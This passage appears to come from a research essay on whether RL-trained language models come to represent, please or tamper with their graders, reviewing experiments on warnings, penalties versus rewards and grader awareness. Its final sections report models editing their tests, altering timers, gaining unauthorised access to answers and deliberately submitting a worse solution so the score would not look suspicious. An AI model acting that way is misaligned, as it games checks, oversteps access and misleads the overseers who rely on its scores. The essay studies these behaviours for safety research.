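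Gallego also reports that reviewing rewards alone encouraged reward hacking in a boat race, where the hidden score fell from 20 to −10. But the visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so the result looks more like a bad strategy that the reviews failed to correct than successful reward hacking.

The warnings helped less in the absent-supervisor task, in which a penalty applies only when somebody is watching. The warnings covered the unwatched episodes, so they supplied information that the original agents lacked. Claude's median hidden score rose from 17 to 25, compared with 41 for the safe route. False alarms also did the most harm in this task. When half of all safe steps triggered a warning, performance fell by 59% in this task, while average performance across the five environments fell by 15%.

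The agents wrote rules that treat the warnings as evidence about hazards. An agent that wanted to be safe would use the warnings this way, whereas a signal minimiser would want only to stop them. The experiment can't distinguish between these two kinds of agent, because the agents could stop the warnings only by avoiding the danger. A tile that silenced the alarm would distinguish them. Nobody trained the models on the warnings, so the results show how well a model can use a negative signal, but not whether training on one would make the model try to minimise it.

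None of these experiments compares penalties with rewards that carry the same information, so they can't show whether penalties are more likely to produce an agent that pursues its signal. For many training methods, the sign probably makes little difference. The self-evaluation study, for example, subtracted a running average from each reward before updating the model. Suppose the office agent does good work half the time and none the other half, and its cost dial reads 2 for good work and 8 for idleness. As rewards, these become −2 and −8, with an average of −5. Subtracting the average leaves 3 for good work and −3 for idleness. A satisfaction dial would give 8 and 2, with an average of 5, and again leave 3 and −3. Once the average has settled, the two dials train the agent identically, unless its behaviour can change how long an episode lasts.

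A language model might still respond differently to a grader described as handing out penalties, because its training text includes a great deal about how people react to punishment. The method of opposing beliefs could test this. Researchers could teach one pair of models that the grader deducts points for the wrong quotation marks and another pair that it awards points for the right ones, then compare the gap within each pair.

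### Knowing the grader, pleasing it and tampering with it

A trained model can have part of a signal minimiser's motivation without the rest. It might represent its grader but ignore it, or try to please the grader without tampering with the channel that carries the signal.

The evidence that models represent their graders is good, and not all of it comes from what they write. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports on two of its models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to exploit, and the difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward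 fell.

The o3 results are evidence of a preference for the grader's approval, at least in copies without safety training, but that is different from a preference for a low number. In the style tests, a model that sided with the grader still wrote working code for the user, much as an office agent might format its letters to suit the operator instead of the client. In the promise test, the model completed the task by breaking the promise, so that test didn't set the grader against the task either. Turner's test for a reward optimizer is whether the agent would choose reward without the completed task. The model that answered 4 when a user wanted an odd number did choose reward over the task, but Højmark and colleagues picked that transcript as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

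Models also interfere with the channel, as the coding agents did when they altered their timers. Højmark and colleagues mention a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Doing this required more than a habit of passing tests, since the model had to predict how somebody would react to its score.

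Redwood Research's two models provide the most direct evidence linking tampering to pleasing the grader. Training that rewarded them for editing their tests also made them more responsive to the grader's preferences in general. It is unknown whether a model that had learned to care about its grader's approval would then edit the grader if it got the chance. These experiments also stop at the end of a task, so they don't show whether any model would try to protect its score afterwards.
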